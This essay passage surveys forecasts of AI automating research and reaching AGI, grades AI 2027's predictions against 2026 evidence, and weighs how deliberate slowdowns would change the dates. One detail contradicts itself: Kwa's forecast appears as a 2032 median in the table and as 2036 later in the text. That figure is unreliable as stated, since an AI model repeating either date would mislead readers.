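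In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if the technology improves quickly. They distinguish three steps: inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. They think the last step determines the speed of the transformation, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to raise productivity in factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, makes a similar point about the "enormous inertia" of the real world in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

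This argument is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI research, because AI companies don't have to persuade anyone else to use their tools, and their own staff adopt new models almost at once. So AI research could be automated in 2028 while most other jobs change slowly. The main disagreement is over whether very capable AI would find ways around the delays, for example by running a new business instead of joining an existing one.

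| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa (February 2026) | AI does over 99% of AI research | Median 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg (November 2026) | Minimal AGI | Provisionally 65% before 2028 |
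| Legg (earlier interview) | Full AGI | 3 to 6 years after minimal AGI |
| Hassabis (2026) | Human-level thinking across a broad range | 2028 or 2029 |
| AI academics (2023) | Machines better at every possible task | Median 2047 |
| AI academics (2023) | Every occupation fully automatable | Median 2116 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | AI transforms the economy | Decades |

### The record so far

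Old forecasts have a mixed record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Legg both settled on the late 2020s by comparing computers with the brain, and neither has changed his date much since. Cotra used a more careful version of the same method in 2020 and got a median of 2050 for AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. A later model by Davidson gave 2040 for AGI, but gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Recent forecasts of this kind have mostly been too late. People can also easily admire the early forecasters whose dates now look good and forget the others.

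In the best-known recent forecast, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of a fictional company that fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for a coder slightly stronger than the Automated Coder was 2030.

The December 2025 model put that coder about five years later than one of the models behind the scenario had. Roughly two of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated. The older model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and it had a bug. So the date first moved years later, mainly because of corrections to the model, and then years earlier because of new evidence. Such large swings suggest that even the best current models have very wide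 margins of error.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. In August the forecasters put it at 70% to 90%. The overall pace is an average of quite different results.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* for 2026 | What happened, mostly by its authors' account |
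|---|---|
| AI takes over much of the coding early in the year | Largely correct |
| Revenue of the leading AI company | Behind in February, later ahead |
| AI's contribution to the speed of research | About 17% of the predicted gain in February; in November, five months ahead, judging by METR's report |
| China's government merges its AI projects by the middle of the year | No sign of it |
| Chinese models trail by about six months | About four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
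| The leading company can protect its models from criminal gangs and insiders | Not yet, if AI agents count among the attackers |
| The public pays much more attention to AI | The largest error, on the survey the authors used |

AI's contribution to research matters most for the rest of the scenario and is the hardest to measure. It moved from far behind to ahead partly because progress sped up and partly because the estimate now comes from a better source.

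Naam reads the same record very differently. According to Naam, the scenario had AI completing 11-hour tasks 80% of the time by July 2026, but AI inside OpenAI that month reached the same success rate on research tasks of about 15 minutes. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added a figure of about 9 minutes for Google and argued that OpenAI's figure had grown far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

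The two scales measure different things, as Naam acknowledges. METR times skilled programmers who are new to a project, and an expert in that field can be up to ten times as fast. Naam's estimate for GPT-6 Astra on METR's scale, based on the model's other scores, is also about 11 hours. The scenario was therefore nearly right on the scale it used, and the dispute is about whether that scale shows what AI can do at work.

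The choice of scale greatly changes the date. If AI must reliably complete month-long projects (about 167 working hours) before it can replace researchers, and task length doubles every four months, reaching that point takes about 16 months from a starting length of 11 hours but more than three years from 15 minutes. It would take longer still if Naam is right that the doublings inside OpenAI are slower.

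The doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR describes doesn't refute Naam, because nearly all of it came from people working with AI. AI can save a researcher a lot of time by doing many short tasks unsupervised. But a Superhuman AI Researcher must do the whole job without human supervision, and no published data yet show AI getting close to this. On present evidence, automated research in 2027 is a real possibility, but the AI Futures Project is too confident in calling it likely.

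### Where deliberate slowdowns fit in

Most of these models forecast what is technically possible. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project hadn't said clearly whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as it technically can, and the November dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Kwa's date of 2036 has a similar condition. The AI Futures Project's forecasters are calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they hope their forecast will not come true.

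A forecast of what will actually happen must include the chance of such a slowdown, and that chance has grown. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for companies to slow the release of their most advanced models without pausing, which Legg considered worth thinking about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each generation takes four months to develop, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to about seven months, so five generations take nearly three years instead of 20 months.

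A limit on computing power would work differently, by leaving researchers with fewer experiments. The August version of the AI Futures Model simulates the training of the leading model, partly to estimate the effect of such limits. Both kinds of rule would delay some stages more than others. A wait between generations would barely affect an AI that is already nearly finished, but it would add the most time between automated research and superintelligence, where the forecasts have generations following each other fastest.
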